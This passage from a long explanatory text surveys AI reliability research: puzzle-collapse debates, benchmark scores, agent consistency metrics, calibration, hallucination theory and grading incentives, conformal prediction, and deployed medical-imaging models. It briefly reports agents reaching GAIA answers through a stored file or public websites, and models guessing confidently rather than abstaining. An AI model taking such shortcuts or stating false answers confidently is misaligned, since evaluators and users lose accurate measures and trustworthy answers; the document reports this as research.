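| 10 | 1,023 | 6% |

This calculation does not explain everything that Shojaee and colleagues found. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help, which suggests that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure and not just finding one.

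Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test itself caused much of the collapse. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The researchers had used a three-seat boat for six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible, and then counted every answer as a failure. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models' outputs gave only part of the list of moves, with a note that the rest was left out to save space. Several models produced correct programs when asked for one that would print the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens.

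Output limits explain fewer of the failures than Lawsen's reply suggests. Lawsen estimates 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models failed before reaching 9. The program is also a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised, and Lawsen admits running too few trials to draw firm conclusions. Impossible puzzles cannot explain the failures on small river crossings either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

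Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials for each puzzle size. To avoid requiring a long answer, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position already reached. The model still struggled at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from 4 disks and often making legal moves back and forth without solving the puzzle.

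The model did much better on river crossings that had a solution. It reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs and a four-seat boat, which takes nearly 200 moves. With four seats, one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the long answer repeats a short pattern. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. Answer length alone is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and no single error rate per move applies to every puzzle.

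In these puzzle experiments, all on models from 2025, success on small cases did not guarantee success on larger ones under the same rules. Models' limits have risen considerably since then.

### What success on new problems shows

The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from problems that developers could not have copied into the training data. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.50% for leading models in its spring 2026 paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software, the setup it treats as the fair comparison.

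Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose similarly. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer distinguish the best models.

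These results are evidence against the view that language models only repeat what they have seen, because memorised answers cannot explain success in an unfamiliar game. They also seem to weaken Marcus's prediction that larger systems would not overcome the problem, if it means that they would fail on anything new. But a new problem can still be of a familiar kind. Developers can train models on the public example games and on large amounts of other mathematics, just as Sun and colleagues' weather model could forecast strong storms in one ocean after training on similar storms in others. OpenAI also paid for much of FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, though Epoch AI held some back.

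The scores also do not isolate the effect of size, because developers changed the training methods and the software around the models too. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% in one set of software and 99.9% on the same day in another, which used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory of earlier moves.

Both benchmarks report average success on tasks that can be scored exactly. A model could do very well on them and still fail when a user rewords a request or repeats it.

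### Running the same task five times

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how language models perform when their tasks are repeated or reworded. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, as agents that used tools over many steps. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, files or calculation. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent must follow a set of rules when changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

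Each agent attempted each task five times. If p is the share of a task's five runs that succeed, the task's score is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and the agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Consistency therefore differs from accuracy, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent (12.9%) and the most accurate (79.2%) both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

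For robustness, the researchers changed the conditions and compared the results:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under changed conditions}}{\text{ordinary accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

They did this in three ways. They had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors. They made tools fail, for instance by timing out. They also changed the data format, such as how tools wrote dates and named fields.

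After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. To calculate the calibration score, tasks are grouped by similar confidence, and the average gap between each group's stated confidence and its success rate is subtracted from 1. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help in deciding which answers to check.

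Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives overall reliability scores of 0.79 on GAIA and 0.89 on τ-bench. Each score is the average of consistency, robustness and a combined measure of how well the model's confidence predicts its success. The table adds details from the GAIA results and from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
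| Outcome consistency | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Similar mix of actions in each run | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Similar order of actions in each run | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Robustness to paraphrase | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.76 | 0.72 |

### Small gains in reliability

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA, where agents have many more ways to approach a task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from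 run to run because they have more ways of solving a task.

Paraphrasing a task could still reduce accuracy. On GAIA, robustness to paraphrase ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the agent with the highest overall reliability scored only 0.77. Its accuracy was 68.5% with the original wording, which implies about 53% with the paraphrases. Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, perhaps because its rules and tools leave fewer ways to act on a misunderstanding. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so some of the loss may come from versions that accidentally changed the meaning.

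Most agents coped well with tool faults, but this test was milder than it sounds. The program introduced a fault into 20% of calls and then, according to the published pseudocode, retried the call up to three times with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The share of calls that returned a fault to the agent was therefore only about

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$$

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, dropping low-confidence tasks hardly raised most models' accuracy on the rest.

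The apparent size of the overall gain depends partly on the scale. Across both benchmarks, the least reliable agent scores 0.69 for reliability with an accuracy of 16.7%, and the most reliable scores 0.87 with 74.6%. The most reliable agent is thus 58% closer to a perfect reliability score and 70% closer to perfect accuracy, so the two gains are more similar than they appear from the raw scores. Outcome consistency is almost the same for both agents, at 0.80 and 0.83, which supports the researchers' view that it is a separate problem.

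Running each task only five times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would average 0.2 because five runs cannot split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck. The researchers chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate the underlying success rate. It replaced a faulty formula in their preprint that scored every task 0 unless its runs all agreed.

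The researchers acknowledge other limits. They used two benchmarks, with only one set of supporting software for each, and a language model judged whether agents had broken safety rules. They turned off random word choice where possible, so agents may be less consistent in normal use. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, each task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of accuracy. While checking their software, they found that agents could reach GAIA's answers in a stored file or on public websites, and they blocked access to both before the final tests.

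In response to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that is always right is also consistent, but say that current agents are far from that point. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in usefulness if one fails on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid and the other fails unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency is not always desirable, since someone who asks for new ideas does not want the same list every time.

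### From one success to many

An average success rate of 90% leaves this difference open. If every run of every task has a 90% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of five successes in a row is

$$0.9^5 = 0.59$$

and the outcome consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. But if the agent always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, it completes five successful runs on 90% of them, and its outcome consistency is 1. A benchmark that runs each task once gives the same result for both agents.

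The same multiplication applies to the steps within a task. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right with a probability of 99% completes all of them with a probability of

$$0.99^{100} = 0.37$$

if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. Correction makes a large difference. If the agent notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps go permanently wrong, and the chance of finishing rises to about 90%. Lawsen makes a similar objection to arguments that long answers must fail because small errors multiply.

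It is also doubtful that agents built on the same model fail independently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which such agents tended to fail together. Suppose three agents check a payment and each misses 10% of errors. If their failures were independent, all three would miss only 0.1% of errors, but if they always failed on the same cases, all three would miss 10%. Adding copies of one model may therefore give much less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

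The research organisation METR measures how a model's success rate changes with task length. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, tests the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about 3 hours.

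If the chance of failure were constant for each hour of task length, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of

$$16 \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 5.2 \text{ hours}$$

The measured value is lower, so the model fails on shorter tasks more often than this simple rule predicts. Some failures, such as those caused by a misread instruction or a missing skill, presumably have little to do with task length. The gap may be even wider, because 16 hours is a lower bound and METR considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks.

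Many uses need a success rate well above 80%. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the 3-hour horizon at 80% success implies a 99% horizon of about 8 minutes. This extrapolation would be hard to check. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 tasks of that length without a single failure, and nearly all of them would have to be free of grading errors, whereas almost half of the airline tasks in τ-bench were faulty.

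## Whether a system can tell when it is wrong

A system that makes many mistakes can still be useful if it flags the answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 medical scans and gets 50 wrong, and a doctor has time to recheck 100. If the 100 scans with the lowest confidence scores contain 45 of the errors, the doctor misses only 5. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, the doctor can expect to catch 5 and miss 45. The classifier is 95% accurate in both cases. Marcus's complaints about hidden errors, small changes and unfamiliar data are therefore much weaker against a system that is good at flagging its likely mistakes.

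### Confidence that matches the success rate

A classifier turns its final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax. Engineers usually treat the largest of these numbers as the network's confidence in its answer. Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual share of right answers. If a network gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, there is a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

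$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\right|$$

Here B_m is a group of answers and n is the total number of answers. If the same network also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that group has no gap, and the overall error is 10 points.

Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A system that always states its average success rate has a calibration error of zero, but its users cannot tell which answers to check. A system can also discriminate perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gets 70 of 100 questions right, and states 100% confidence when it is right and 90% when it is wrong, its calibration error is 27 percentage points, yet a user who rejects every answer below 95% confidence removes all the errors. Discrimination matters most to someone deciding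 which answers to check, while calibration matters more to someone weighing a risk, such as a doctor deciding whether the chance of a tumour justifies an operation.

### Overconfident networks and a simple repair

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the accurate image classifiers of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had a calibration error of 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet, a much older and less accurate five-layer design.

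The training loss may explain why networks become overconfident. For each example, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still reduce the loss by raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, so training keeps pushing confidence up. That extra confidence may not be justified on new pictures. In one run, the error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on them got worse. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that this is the cause.

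Their fix, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number T before softmax. If there are only two categories and their scores differ by 4, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 98.2%. Setting T = 2 reduces the difference to 2 and the confidence to 88.1%. The same category still comes first, so accuracy does not change. Engineers choose T by minimising the loss on held-out examples.

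| Network and data | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Text classifier, news articles | 8.02% | 4.11% |

Since adjusting one number removes most of the error, this overconfidence looks more like a side effect of training than a basic limit of neural networks. But the method assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the held-out examples. Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested networks on shifted data and found, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports, that calibration got worse along with accuracy. A temperature that suited ordinary pictures did not keep confidence accurate on badly damaged ones. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks kept it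 more accurate.

The 2021 paper also found that newer image classifiers, especially those without convolution, were better calibrated and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift. The overconfidence seen in 2017 was therefore partly due to the designs of that period.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Another approach is to flag unfamiliar inputs, whatever the network's answer. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel (2017) proposed a simple baseline that rejects an input if its highest softmax probability is low. Unfamiliar inputs tend to get lower probabilities, but there are many exceptions.

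Matthias Hein and colleagues (2019) proved that ReLU classifiers can be extremely confident far from their training data. Take almost any input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and far enough out the last piece never ends, so each category's score becomes

$$z_i = a_i\alpha + b_i$$

The score of the category with the largest slope a_i exceeds the others by an ever-growing margin, so the confidence approaches 100%. Temperature scaling only delays this, because T is fixed. The theorem does not directly cover photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness, but the striped "school bus" shows that a network can also be highly confident about a meaningless image within the permitted range.

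A separate model could instead estimate how probable each input is. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) trained such models on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles, then tested them on photographs of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures, because house-number photographs have smoother, less varied pixels that are easy for these models to predict. Developers can train a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but they can't collect examples of everything a system might receive.

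### What language models signal

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities give a measure of its confidence even when its text expresses none. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, its initial training on text. It is less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, part of the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot.

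The confidence that models state in words has often been much worse calibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions released in early 2025, the first models tested got fewer than 15% right and had calibration errors above 70%. The exam exaggerates the problem because its makers kept only questions that leading models had failed. Even a model with perfect calibration on ordinary questions would look overconfident on questions chosen this way. Rabanser and colleagues found noticeably better calibration in recent agents, though on GAIA the agents got no better at ranking their successes above their failures by confidence.

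Disagreement between repeated answers is another signal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three dates, all wrong. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of disagreement into a detector that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy:

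$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Three different dates give an entropy of 1.10, and three identical dates give 0. The method catches guesses that vary, but not a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Anthropic has studied where such guesses come from inside one of its models. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) reports that Anthropic found a circuit that produces "I don't know" and is on by default. A signal for familiar names switches the circuit off. This signal depends on whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the requested fact, so it can fire when the model lacks that fact, and the model then makes something up.

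Factual tests that record abstentions show large differences between models. AA-Omniscience, from the company Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model did not get right and reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. According to the website Live in the Future, this rate was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of all questions right, so it was wrong on about

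$$0.43 \times 0.86 = 37\%$$

and declined only about 6%. Roughly 4 in 10 of the answers it gave were false.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a far better result. On a revised version of the test, an unreleased Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. More than 9 in 10 of the answers it gave must have been right, whether the 4.2% is a share of all questions or only of those it didn't answer correctly. This is one news report about a model that outsiders cannot yet use. If the result holds up, it shows that a language model can recognise most of the gaps in its factual knowledge, at least on short questions.

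### Why training and grading reward guessing

 

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, trace false answers to two stages of development. Their account of the first stage, pretraining, starts from a yes-or-no question: is this statement valid? Any language model can serve as a classifier for that question by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They prove that

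$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If nothing in the training text reveals someone's birthday, the classifier can only guess, so its misclassification rate is 50% and the model's error rate approaches 100%.

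The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many are missing from it. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More reasoning does not supply a birthday that is missing from the training text. In *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations*, Storchan contrasts this limit with counting the letters in a word, which a reasoning model can do by spelling the word out.

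Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 1% chance of being right then expects to score more by guessing than by abstaining. Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

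$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary grading, it expects 0.6 points and should guess.

How answers are graded can change which model looks better. IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* describes a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in which OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but was wrong 75% of the time. The table applies different penalties to OpenAI's published figures.

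| SimpleQA, per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Score if errors cost nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if errors cost 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if errors cost 3 points | −201 | −56 |

Even the more cautious model would have scored higher under either penalty by declining every question. But the instructions mentioned no penalty, so these scores do not show how the models would behave if told about one.

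The argument from incentives is persuasive, but the 2025 paper does not train models under both kinds of grading to measure the difference. The peer-reviewed version is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Its core experiments give four leading models different instructions about abstaining, according to the code page *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, so they test the effect of prompts rather than training. Grading is probably not the only cause of hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* points to human raters, who prefer answers that agree with them and whose ratings guide later training. The remedy also works only if a model can distinguish a 60% chance of being right from an 80% chance.

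### Whether false answers are unavoidable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no change to training or grading can eliminate false answers. Their proof lists all the models of some kind as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines the "truth" so that the right answer to each prompt differs from the answer of the model with the same number:

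$$f(s_i) \ne h_i(s_i)$$

Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. A stronger version makes the right answer to prompt s_i differ from the answers of all models up to h_i, so model h₂₀ is wrong on s₂₀ and every later prompt.

The proof is sound, but it applies to every computer program, including those in pocket calculators, and it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' own answers. It does not show that there is any question people actually ask that a model cannot answer correctly. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, add that a model can be wrong on infinitely many prompts and still make errors extremely rarely. For example, if users send prompt s_i with probability 2^(−(i+1)), all the prompts from s₂₀ onwards have a combined probability of 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

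Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as one likes. Their theorem assumes nothing about how one question relates to another, so the data would presumably have to cover nearly every likely prompt. The theorem counters the claim that such a low error rate is impossible, but it does not show that developers can achieve one.

A more direct way to avoid false answers is to abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise outputs "I don't know". It never gives a false answer, but it would be of limited use as a chatbot. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem does not apply to models with access to outside knowledge. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*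 argues that false answers are avoidable but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer.

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that some tasks, when large enough, need more computing steps than a language model performs, so the model will unavoidably hallucinate and a second model often cannot check the result. For a prompt of N tokens, a standard language model performs about N²d operations to produce its next token, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. By comparison, multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the textbook method takes n³ multiplications, and checking by brute force that a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 6 × 10^16 others.

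This limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Sikka and Sikka measured one small model performing about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, while multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes a million multiplications. The theorem therefore does not rule out the model multiplying them correctly, although having enough operations does not guarantee that it will. A model that writes out its working also repeats the computation for every token. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) proved that, with enough written steps, models of this design can in principle solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because they can write too few tokens. That objection still applies to very large tasks.

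Sikka and Sikka also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the full computation, and they do not consider a model that declines the task. A model also does not have to do the calculation itself, since it can write a short program and run it. They accept that composite systems and several models working together can do more. Dir.bg's *Учени*, which notes that the paper had not been peer reviewed, reports that Vishal Sikka conceded the same in an interview with *Wired*.

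Web search reduces false answers from language models but does not eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which starts conversations with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search reduced the share of references that failed a check from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims that their source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search can therefore find a real document that the model then misreports, a problem also relevant to the false citations lawyers have filed in court.

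### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works with any model, however badly calibrated.

For a classifier, the engineer needs some labelled examples that played no part in training, say 99 of them. Each example gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the network gave to the right label, so a high score means that the network did badly. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff q. For a new picture, the system returns every label that satisfies

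$$1 - \text{probability of the label} \le q$$

If q is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. A picture that the network rates 55% dog, 30% wolf and 10% fox gets the set {dog, wolf}, while an easy picture may get {dog} alone. A poor network usually produces large sets, so users can see that it has hardly narrowed down the answer.

The guarantee follows from counting. If the new picture comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score for the right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The right label is in the set if that score falls in the lowest 90 places, which has a probability of 90%, or slightly more if there are ties. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples and the new picture does not affect their joint probability. Data from a new hospital or camera can break that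 assumption, and the coverage may then fall well below 90%.

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over cases. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have light skin and 10% have dark skin, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of the first group but only 18% of the second:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.18 = 0.90$$

The system meets its guarantee but is nearly useless for patients with dark skin. The engineer can fix this by computing a separate cutoff for each group, which requires labelled examples from both. This fix can't be extended to individual patients without further assumptions about the data, because Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) proved that a method that guaranteed coverage for every possible input would then have to return sets too large to be useful.

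A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) adapted the method to remove doubtful claims from a response. Their system splits the response into separate claims, scores each one and deletes those that score below a cutoff set using labelled examples. The remaining text is entirely correct with a probability of 80–90%, depending on the setting, and usually includes most of the original. This probability is again an average over questions like the labelled ones, so a user cannot rely on it for a single unusual question.

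## How deployed systems perform

Benchmark results and coverage guarantees apply to cases like the ones researchers collected. Records from hospitals, roads and offices show how systems perform on the inputs users supply, and how much harm the systems' errors cause. But many of these records list failures without counting successes, so they show that an error can happen but not how often.

How much a field study can prove depends on its design. A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence because chance decides which people the system serves, so any other differences between the groups are due to luck. A comparison with people doing the same task is weaker because the conditions never match exactly. Outside validation, which tests a finished model on data from a place that supplied none of its training data, is weaker still. It can reveal a loss of accuracy, but it usually relies on stored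 data, so nobody acts on the model's answers. An incident report may explain a single failure in detail, but it cannot show how often such failures occur.

### X-rays from other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

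| Training data | New X-rays, same source | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources seems much better than the others, but on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone it scored 0.805, and on NIH's alone 0.733. It did well on the mixture because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ignores the patient's lungs and labels every Mount Sinai X-ray as pneumonia therefore has an AUC of

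$$\frac{0.92 + 0.80}{2} = 0.86$$

Networks can easily learn to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one solely for this task, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source. Another network distinguished X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 images. The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

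To test whether networks use differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals as a shortcut, researchers built training sets that each had 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from them and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the imbalance raised the score to 0.899 at those two hospitals but lowered it to 0.641 in Indiana.

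The drop in performance would matter in a clinic. When the threshold was chosen separately for each test set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network trained on both hospitals' ordinary data wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from those hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana. But Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise. Performance was also significantly worse at the new hospital in only three of five comparisons. The hospitals labelled pneumonia differently, which may account for some of the drop.

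DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 also relied on shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team audited hundreds of models at a time when sceptics suspected these systems of using irrelevant details, such as arrows on the images. The team's computer science school warned that the shortcuts could cause misdiagnoses if hospitals used the models (Allen School, 2021). Both studies are evidence of a risk to patients, but neither measured harm.

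### The "transferability crisis" in biology

In *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026) argue that biologists routinely mistake a good test score for evidence that a model will work elsewhere. Their *PLOS Biology* article is an opinion piece with no new experiments. They cite a network trained on over 3 million pictures from automatic wildlife cameras in 18 American studies. It identified animals with about 97% accuracy on data from its own source, but with as little as 36% on other collections from the same region. In another example, the models that scored best on standard measures of bird posture tracking were not the most accurate when researchers checked the results by hand.

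O'Shea-Wheller and Murray go further than their evidence when they conclude that most, if not all, measures of transferability are "severely misleading unless applied within highly constrained scenarios". The 36% figure is the worst result from one study, and *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (2026), a systematic review of wildlife-camera systems, describes the findings as conflicting: some models lose much of their accuracy at new locations, while others trained on broad data from many sites transfer acceptably. Miller and colleagues' straight lines also show that test scores can often predict which of two models will do better on a new source. The examples support a narrower claim, that a model's score on one source does not show how accurate it will be on another.

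The article's main practical proposal is that users test models on their own labelled pictures, using the preview tools available on sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. A few hundred pictures are enough for a rough estimate, but wildlife cameras often take bursts of nearly identical pictures, so users would have to choose ones from separate occasions. Users who skip the test may learn of a failure too late. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren’t as smart as we think* includes a warning that people often notice a failure only after "extensive damage is done".

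### A randomised trial in breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

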